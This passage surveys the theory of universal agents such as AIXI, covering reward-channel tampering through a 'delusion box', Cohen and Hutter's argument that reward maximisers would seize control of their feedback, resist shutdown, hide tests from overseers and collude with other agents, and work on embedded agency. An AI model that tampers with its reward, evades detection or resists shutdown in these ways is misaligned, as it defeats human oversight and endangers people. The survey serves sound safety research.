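These results show that an agent can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in general environments without searching through plans or keeping an explicit model of the world. The view that a universal agent defines intelligence can therefore use optimal behaviour as its standard without requiring either mechanism. However, a program that predicts returns well might still model the world implicitly, by simulating it internally.

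### AIXI as the upper limit

The most prominent recent statement of the view is *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, published in June 2026. It treats intelligence as a continuum measured, at least in principle, by the Legg-Hutter score. The report places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the point where a system matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well beyond that, and the report's example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem. AIXI is at the top of the scale, and real systems can only approach it.

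Defining general intelligence by a universal agent gives forecasters a second way to think about superintelligence. Extrapolating from present systems may mislead them if later systems work differently, but they can also reason down from the theoretical limit. AIXI, for example, provides an upper bound on how much any system can learn on average from a given amount of data.

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with a neural network together with its training procedure, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience. A model that has finished training should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tasks. As the set widens towards all computable tasks, AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually. They also argue that training large models to predict text can approximate universal prediction,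 but this is a claim about trained systems, which the theorems on AIXI cannot settle.

Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI is incomputable and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. They also concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. They accept that AIXI falls outside its own set of computable hypotheses, and point to recent work that extends the theory to worlds containing universal agents.

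Genewein and colleagues concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. One could restrict the set of worlds, but that builds in strong assumptions. A milder remedy is to choose a universal machine on which the worlds we care about have short programs. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. For example, if translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Each universal machine defines its own scale of intelligence and its own AIXI, which scores highest on that scale. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

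## The view that a universal agent would take control of its own reward

AIXI gets its top score by collecting reward, but that reward is only a number that arrives with each percept, and AIXI's equation has no term for the task the designers had in mind. AIXI will therefore take a course of action that fixes the number at 1 without doing the task, if its mixture assigns that course a high enough probability of success.

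Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to teach it through that channel. Hutter had considered the possibility too, writing in his book on AIXI that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought AIXI would probably not hack its own feedback, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. Yudkowsky later wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions, but in 2022 he co-wrote a detailed argument for a similar conclusion.

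### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave Yudkowsky's worry a formal setting. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the task takes place, and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action also has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out $o^{e}_t$ and the box runs the program $d_t$, the agent receives

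$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t).$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions divide in this way. A robot that can reach its own camera cable has something like a delusion box, and so does a program that can edit the file holding its score.

None of this requires a change to the agent-environment interface, because the box is part of the environment and the universal prior already includes environments that contain one.

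Ring and Orseau compare four agents. All of them plan as AIXI does, but they differ in what counts as success and in how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in each percept | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
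| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible by a distant date | Mostly leaves it alone |

For the reward-seeker, let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a working box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step if it ignores that box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since a working box pays 1. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

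$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the task gives a reward of 0.7 per step, the threshold is about 0.77. This bound is cautious because it assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing and that not trying leads to the best possible result.

In a more ordinary case, the agent needs much less confidence. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.7 per step, while gaining control of the box takes ten steps without reward and then gives 1 per step.

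| Steps remaining | Doing the task | Taking the box |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 34 | 23.8 | 24 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 990 |

The box is better when 34 or more steps remain. With geometric discounting over an infinite horizon, the task has value 0.7 and the box has value $\gamma^{10}$, so the box is better if $\gamma$ is above about 0.965.

The agent may also doubt that the box will work. If it gives the box a probability $p$ of working, and returns to the task after ten wasted steps if it doesn't, then with $n$ steps remaining the attempt is worthwhile when

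$$(n-10)(0.7+0.3p)>0.7n.$$

With 1,000 steps remaining, any $p$ above about 2.4 per cent is enough. As with the untried button in the earlier example, the agent gives up some reward once for a lasting gain. The risk of a permanent loss is a stronger deterrent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that people will catch the agent reaching for the box and switch it off for good, even a box that is certain to work brings only 693 on average, less than the 700 from doing the task.

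### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Replacing reward with a goal doesn't help if the goal is defined over observations. A robot told to build a wall, and judged by its camera images, can satisfy its goal with fake images of a finished wall. It could produce them with what Ring and Orseau call a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success with each step of delay. If faking the images takes three steps and building the wall takes ten, their bound implies that the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that one exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

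The prediction-seeker also ends up using the delusion box, but for a different reason. Many possible environments contain a box, so together they have more prior weight than any one of them. The agent therefore makes fewer mistakes in learning that a box exists than it would in learning exactly how the world works. Once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce predictable observations and makes no more mistakes.

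The knowledge-seeker tries to reduce the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history. It can't learn which inner environment lies behind the box from output that it programmed itself, so using the box all the time would stop it from learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed, though its design gives it no reason to do anything for people. They present all these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and their argument for the knowledge-seeker uses a version that already knows its environment.

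The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite one number and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged. This weakens Hutter's comparison with hard drugs, because a drug user may lose the ability to think clearly, while the reward-seeker can still see and plan as well as before.

### When the environment can edit the agent

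So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent, because nothing could damage it. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite the program. A device outside the environment, with unlimited speed, still runs the program. Each percept now includes the agent's current program, and each action includes a proposed new one.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and makes the box output a reward of 0.

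1. While the original program is running, an optimal agent sets the box to give a reward of 1.
2. If the environment swaps in the simpleton, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the program is intact, which is also how the survival agent scores.

Both agents look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. The reward-seeker no longer responds to what the designers were rewarding, except where that affects its survival.

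The equivalence is exact only in this special case and for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour from a learning agent. They also assume that the box never fails. If the box needed electricity, the agent would have to protect the power supply as well as its program.

A concern for survival can make an agent timid. Suppose the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks deletion is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. The prediction-seeker needs to watch for threats, but real observations are harder to predict than the ones it makes for itself. The goal-seeker may first look for safety, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also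 protects its program, because a damaged agent can't learn. But it doesn't turn into a survival agent, since staying intact is not enough to learn something new.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent would have a reason to look for a delusion box even if it had only ever earned its reward by doing the task. An agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It cannot tell whether its goal is to bring about whatever in the world pleased the people who sent the reward, or to receive the reward itself.

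Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, with a magic box whose screen always shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the screen, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The number is correct by assumption, so the designers have made no mistake in measuring what they want.

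Two hypotheses now fit every reward the agent has received. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model. Under the distal model, reward equals the number on the screen, so the agent gets more by improving the world. Under the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records, so putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera would work just as well.

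The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the screen and the camera. Its next reward must match the paper, because the reward is whatever number comes through the camera, and this result refutes the distal model. Ordinary training supports both models equally, and any discrepancy between screen and camera favours the proximal model, so no observation can favour the distal one.

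### What the argument assumes

In Hear This Idea, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the step from this ambiguity to a catastrophe.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
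4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies the first two by definition, because its mixture includes every computable hypothesis and its plans take account of what it will learn. Cohen argues that other agents need both to be competent. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, test its guesses and then use what it has learned.

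The example is convincing for agents that keep learning their goal as they work. It is less convincing for a system that receives no reward after training, and some researchers doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. People don't always pursue it either. A comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* points out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave them the feeling of having solved a famous problem. Cohen replies to such doubts that a system is unlikely to maximise reward far better than any person unless it is trying to.

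He is less sure that every advanced agent will plan in the way the second assumption requires, because he has designed a theoretical agent that doesn't. But he designed it that way on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do plan this way.

#### How strong a bias would be needed

The third assumption fails if the distal model is so much simpler than the alternative that a learner never gives the alternative serious weight. Cohen accepts that this would happen in chess. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on a planet that records wins and could be made to record a false one. A chess program would also struggle to find moves that could tell the two apart.

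He answers that an agent working in the real world has to model cameras, computers and people anyway. The proximal hypothesis then adds little complexity, since it only has to specify a different part of that model as the source of reward.

The universal prior can be used to calculate how strong a bias toward the distal model would have to be to deter testing. Assume that the proximal and distal models are the only candidates and that the rewards are those in the delusion box example, with ten steps lost to the test and a reward of 1 at every later step if the proximal model is true. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer than the distal one, testing increases expected reward when more than about 24,000 steps remain. A difference of 20 bits raises this threshold to about 24 million steps, or nine months at one step per second. A difference of 100 bits raises it to about $3\times10^{31}$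 steps, far more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. A large enough bias would therefore protect the signal in practice, but for AIXI, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the choice of universal machine.

Designers might try to create the bias through training, by sometimes covering the camera with a false number and pressing a button that tells the agent to ignore that reward. Cohen replies that the agent can account for this by supposing that reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This exception makes the proximal model slightly longer and doesn't change the distal one. He accepts that many such exceptions might add up to a large bias, and would like someone to investigate whether the approach could work.

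#### Whether the test is cheap

Cohen acknowledges that short-sighted agents are an exception to the fourth assumption. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same rewards, an agent should run the ten-step test only if it assigns the proximal model a probability of at least 25 per cent. For agents that look further ahead, he argues that a brilliant experimenter can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

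A long horizon does make a fixed cost unimportant, but it can't do the same for the risk of permanent shutdown. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model probability $p$, and there is a probability $c$ that people will notice the test and switch the agent off for good. However many steps remain, the test is worthwhile only if

$$c<\frac{0.3p}{0.7+0.3p}.$$

The agent can accept a risk of up to about 18 per cent if $p$ is one half, but only about 0.04 per cent if $p$ is 1 in 1,000. Cohen expects people to shut down an agent that they catch tampering, so an obvious test would be risky. The assumption therefore depends on there being a test that nobody notices or minds. There are probably many such tests in a rich environment, since a sheet of paper can pass in front of a camera for a second without alarming anyone. The agent may not even need to act, because its history already contains a case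 that distinguishes the two models if the camera has ever misread the screen.

### From the signal to the world's energy

An agent that has settled on the proximal model could tape a 1 over its camera and do nothing more. Cohen expects worse because the agent cares about every future reward, and the tape may not last. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and then eliminate anyone who might remove it.

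Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not just change the reward in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. He answered that people might notice the next day and switch the agent off. Wherever the agent takes over the reward channel, it still needs to stop everyone else from interfering.

There is also no obvious point at which the protection is good enough. In Cohen's example, an agent might raise the probability of a million years of maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. The improvement is only nine in ten million, but the agent will use any amount of energy to get it if it has no other use for the energy. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats that more energy could help guard against. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so the agent would compete with them for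 it even without being hostile to them.

The same arithmetic gives the agent a reason for caution. Cohen concedes that an agent almost certain of its future reward should avoid things nobody has tried, such as taking its own computer apart. A vast new defence project could also go wrong, so it makes sense only if it removes more risk than it adds. The argument also needs a very long horizon, because the threat of an asteroid in a thousand years makes no practical difference to an agent with $\gamma=0.99$.

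Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on what the agent can do. A program that can only make legal chess moves almost certainly has no way to seize power. Cohen thinks an agent with a rich enough set of actions probably does have a way, but he offers no specific plan. One of his proposals is meant to make this assumption false by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. When an interviewer pointed out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, he agreed that doing so was hard.

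The sixth assumption is plausible for a contest between one very capable agent and people acting alone, but people might have other advanced agents to help them. Cohen expects those agents to change sides. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them for ever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could also cooperate while giving up little, since one defence against comets would protect both. Rewarding one agent for thwarting another seems unstable to him, because the first to gain an advantage could keep it. These arguments hold only if the helping agents are far-sighted reward maximisers that have settled on the proximal model. An agent that looks only an hour ahead, or that doesn't act for reward at all, would gain nothing from the offer.

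## The view that the agent cannot be cleanly separated from its world

In Ring and Orseau's experiment with a rewritable program, the environment could replace the agent's code, but a device outside the environment still ran whatever code was there. No real machine has such a device, because the processor that runs an AI system is part of the world. It sits in a building, draws power from the grid, and can overheat, fail or lose data.

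Two groups of researchers reject a fixed line between agent and environment, for different reasons. Researchers on embedded agency hold that an agent is part of the world it acts on, so any theory that puts its reasoning outside the world leaves out something basic. Some reinforcement learning theorists accept a model in which actions go out and percepts come in, but they think where to draw the line depends on how one chooses to describe the system. A robot's camera can be part of the agent in one description and part of the environment in another. Moving the line inward from the camera to the processor doesn't meet the first group's objection, because the processor is also a physical object.

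### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the first objection with two characters. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic. Another example of a dualistic agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can change his brain.

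Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These features depend on one another. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change. A world much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear which events count as her output.

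Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from the contrast: how Emmy chooses, how she models the world, how she can trust the more capable agents she builds or becomes, and how she keeps her own parts working towards her goals.

### Choosing without a function

AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions. This works because every candidate program accepts any sequence of actions and returns percepts, so AIXI can work out what would follow from an action it will never take. Emmy's action is one more fact about the world, and only one action will ever happen. If she knows her own program well enough to be certain that she won't do $A$, the probability of an outcome $B$ given $A$ is

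$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0},$$

which has no value.

An agent that uses logical proof to reason about its own actions can still go wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows. In this problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its simple world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

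1. Suppose that a proof of $P$ exists. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the world pays 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. The agent can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

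With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The proof contains no mistake, so more thinking won't correct the choice.

Occasional random actions would give the agent evidence about both bills. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished and look profitable, but a candidate with a settled policy of stealing would not be hired.

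The interviewer responds to a policy and not just to an act. A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same feature. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, but if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice's best choice with a low card therefore depends on what she would have done with a high one. The standard formalism cannot represent this dependence, because its environment responds only to actions.

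Nobody can yet state formally how an agent should reason about an action it won't take. There must be some sound way to do it, since people take the $10 without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant present this as a puzzle and don't predict that advanced AI will leave $10 bills on the table.

### A world too large to model

Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, cannot store an exact model of a world that contains her, because that model would have to include an exact model of herself. Bayesian learning, however, starts from complete hypotheses and discards those that fail. Even if none of them is true, the Bayesian mixture gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives them, a property called dominance. Demski and Garrabrant therefore argue that AIXI's prior need not assume a computable world, and they describe the prior as competing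 with every computable predictor.

Other guarantees fail when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the agent will swing forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. The optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant cite for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

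In some worlds, no model an agent forms can be correct. Someone mapping a road under construction cannot draw an accurate map if the builders will look at it and then choose a different route. Players who try to predict each other in a game face a similar circularity, which reflective oracles were designed to handle.

### Successors and subsystems

An agent that improves itself, or builds another agent to help it, must trust something more capable than itself whose actions it cannot predict. A driver can plan a route to an unfamiliar city and work out the details on the way, but this kind of trust is harder for formal agents. By Löb's theorem, an agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self simply because it trusts its own reasoning. An agent that trusts its future self without any such grounds may put off an important task forever, because it always expects to do it later.

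The successor also needs a goal, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could write one out exactly. A measurable stand-in tends to fail once someone optimises it, which economists call Goodhart's law. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will do better than chance, but the tallest candidates will on average play worse than their height suggests. Harder optimisation can lead to situations in which the stand-in and the goal are unrelated. AIXI's reward is such a stand-in. On this view, its seizure of the reward channel is one case of a wider problem, in which whatever the designers mark as the source of value becomes a target.

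The last problem concerns Emmy's own parts. An agent that builds houses might delegate the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. A designer who writes the subsystem can guard against this, but it is harder when a search finds the subsystem, as in machine learning. The search selects for performance, so it may pick a program that performs well while pursuing a different goal. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things.

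Testing alone can't settle whether such a program is safe. Demski and Garrabrant reduce the question to finding a program that prints only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. To be sure that a program of length $L$ never prints a 0 just by watching it, an observer would have to wait as long as the slowest program of that length that ever prints a 0 takes to print its first one. This wait grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. The bound describes the worst case for an observer who can't read the code, so it also gives a reason to learn how to read it.

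### The anvil argument

A well-known objection to AIXI is that, given a robot body, it would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will still be there to make every later choice correctly. No hypothesis in its prior describes the machine that computes those choices, so none describes that machine's destruction.

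Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 now but damages AIXI's processor, so that for the next 100 steps AIXI picks at random between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. Pressing the button is really worth 51 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 100. Unless AIXI has learned otherwise, its formula values pressing the button at 101, because it assumes that AIXI will choose correctly in all 100 later steps.

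The anvil example makes this failure look broader than it is. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau points out that a dualistic agent can foresee losing its sensors and limbs, because these belong to the environment. It can predict that a falling anvil would end its observations, rewards and influence. It has difficulty with events that change how it computes its actions, as drugs, heat or a blow to the head can do to a person.

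Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with Hutter, replies that AIXI could learn about its own processor too. The definition of AIXI specifies what it does after its own choices, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen, which can happen if an engineer interferes with its processor. Wyeth compares two ways to define what AIXI does in that case.

- AIXI accepts the recorded action and carries on, like a player who takes over the controller from a clumsy friend. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game.
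- AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step, and reasons from those choices in place of the recorded ones.

Suppose AIXI chooses the left button, but an electrode makes its arm press the right one, and its camera shows this. The first version's history records a right press, which matches the image. The second version's history records a choice of left, which doesn't. A world in which electrodes change AIXI's actions would explain the mismatch. AIXI's prior includes such worlds because, from AIXI's side, the interference looks like part of how the environment responds to its choices.

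Wyeth proves that this works exactly. Let $f$ be the rule by which the interference alters actions, $\mu$ the true environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment with the same interference built into it. If $\pi'$ is the version that recalculates, and $f\circ\pi'$ is that version under interference, then

$$V^{f\circ\pi'}_{\mu}=V^{\mathrm{AIXI}}_{\mu_f}.$$

The redefined agent does as well as ordinary AIXI would in a game that sometimes carries out a different action from the one AIXI chose. Wyeth expects that some harmless tampering would teach the agent enough about the physics of its processor to infer that dropping an anvil on it could permanently corrupt its actions. The agent would then have a strong reason not to try it.

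The reply depends on engineers tampering with the agent carefully before they give it powerful actuators. It also assumes that the recalculation goes right, although a real machine would run it on hardware that the same tampering could affect. The reply handles damage to the agent better than improvements to it, since Wyeth could not prove how an approximation of AIXI would evaluate an offer of more computing power. Fox notes in *Anvil Problem* the argument that such a redefinition may solve the problem in practice, but still considers a correct understanding of self-modification essential for research on future AI.

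Both sides of the debate are more confident than the existing proofs justify. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. The theorems that Wyeth and Hutter then proved, for a variant called joint AIXI, give some support to each side.

### An agent made of bits

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) places the whole agent, including its computation, inside the world. Orseau and Ring first limit the agent's memory and its computing time per step. If the agent exceeds the time limit, it outputs a default action. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can rewrite both. No agent can do well in every environment in this setting, because for any agent there is an environment that checks for its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

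Finally, they remove the outside device that ran the code. The agent is now a string of bits on a tape that the environment reads and writes like any other part of its memory. With $\pi_t$ for the contents of that region at step $t$, the best agent is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ represents the designers' beliefs about how the world behaves, $u$ scores the sequence so far, and the starting string $\pi_1$ has a maximum length. AIXI's formula alternates between maxima and sums because the agent chooses again at every step, whereas this one has a single maximum at the start, followed by sums over what the world may do with the bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that picks the starting string, such as a team of programmers, genuinely chooses.

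They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and scores 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may need to detect gliders and get out of their way. The score need not appear anywhere inside the agent. The agent's edge may also blur or disappear once the agent interacts with its surroundings.

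The framework lets researchers ask formally which part of the world an agent is and what it means for an agent to die. It also avoids the self-reference problems that arise in the five-and-ten problem, because it evaluates each starting string by what the world would do with it. The best string may or may not reason about itself.

Critics think this avoids the hard part. *Embedded Agency* objects that the definition relies on a super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside and then places an agent in it, a position Emmy doesn't have. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions reveals much about intelligence. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), announcing work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, says the model fits the real world better than the traditional one. It adds that an agent that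 treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may put off an important task forever, so problems of self-reference return once the agent has to do the reasoning itself.

Orseau accepts that the framework is hard to use and tells critics to "blame the real world". The objection about the designer seems stronger. A formula for choosing the best bits to put into a machine describes the position of AI developers quite well, but it doesn't specify how the machine should think.

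### The line as a choice of description

A practical question led reinforcement learning theorists to the boundary between agent and environment. A program that learns to play Atari games usually shrinks the screen image before processing it. This step can count as part of the agent or the environment, and the program behaves identically either way. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice generally changes the optimal value function $Q^{*}$, which gives the best achievable return after each action in each state.

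Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 in both.

| | Environment shows A or B | Environment hides the difference |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Learner's prediction | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error of the prediction | 0.25 | 0 |
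| Reward that the standard theorem guarantees | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The data and the learner are the same in both columns. With unlimited data, the standard theorem guarantees the best possible value minus twice the square root of the error. In the first column this guarantee is $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$, which is lower than any reward the learner could receive. In the second column the guarantee is 0.5, which is exactly right.

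The optimal policy and its value can also change with the boundary. In the extreme case, the agent could observe the entire memory of the computer that runs the game, including its random number generator, and no outcome would be random to it. Jiang proves that demonstrations by an optimal player with access to more information can be useless to a learner with less. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a lamp reveals which one for a small penalty. A player that can read the random number generator opens the right door at once, without using the lamp. A learner without that access would copy a player that seems to pick each door half the time, and would never learn to use the lamp.

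The expected return of a given policy from the start of the task stays the same under every boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. Jiang then proves performance guarantees that don't depend on the boundary, but doesn't ask theorists to give up guarantees that do, which are easier to work with.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this from value functions to agency itself. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a further choice before deciding whether a system meets each condition, and that these choices together form a reference frame.

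A thermostat's boundary could include the heater or leave it out. Whether the thermostat causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill, so the observer needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. A thermostat with a fixed rule that turns the heating on below 18 degrees is adaptive if adapting only requires its output to change, but not if it requires the rule itself to change.

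Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but passengers have good reasons to measure it against the track. Abel and colleagues themselves mention one principle for choosing a frame, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat a system as an agent when this helps us predict and explain it.

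Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for a physical basis instead. They agree that reinforcement learning has a detailed theory of the environment but no matching theory of the agent, and they want to base one on the thermodynamics of the origin of life.

An experiment on memory shows that the choice of boundary can matter in practice. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, where each agent saw only the cells around it. When a shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. They conclude that the environment served as part of the agent's memory. The experimenters drew this path, so it may have worked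 as a signpost as much as a memory. In another test, a path appeared as the agent moved, which is closer to a trail the agent leaves for itself. An observer who measures an agent's capacity only inside its official boundary may therefore underestimate what it can do.

### A world bigger than any agent

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. If so, an agent may be unable to learn a fixed best policy, and should keep adjusting an approximate one to its latest experience. Researchers usually build this into experiments by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy, but these caps can be arbitrary, and they limit the gains from making the agent larger.

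*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the agent's limits without imposing a cap on its capacity. The environment can carry out any computation, and each of its parts changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, that occupies a finite region of this environment. AIXI and its environment are both unbounded, whereas an embedded automaton is always smaller than the world that contains it, however large its designers make it.

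They also show how the agent-environment interface can reappear inside such a world. If, over some number of steps, the automaton's internal region changes only in response to itself and its input cells, the automaton is mathematically equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observable MDP. Emmy can then be described in the same terms as Alexei.

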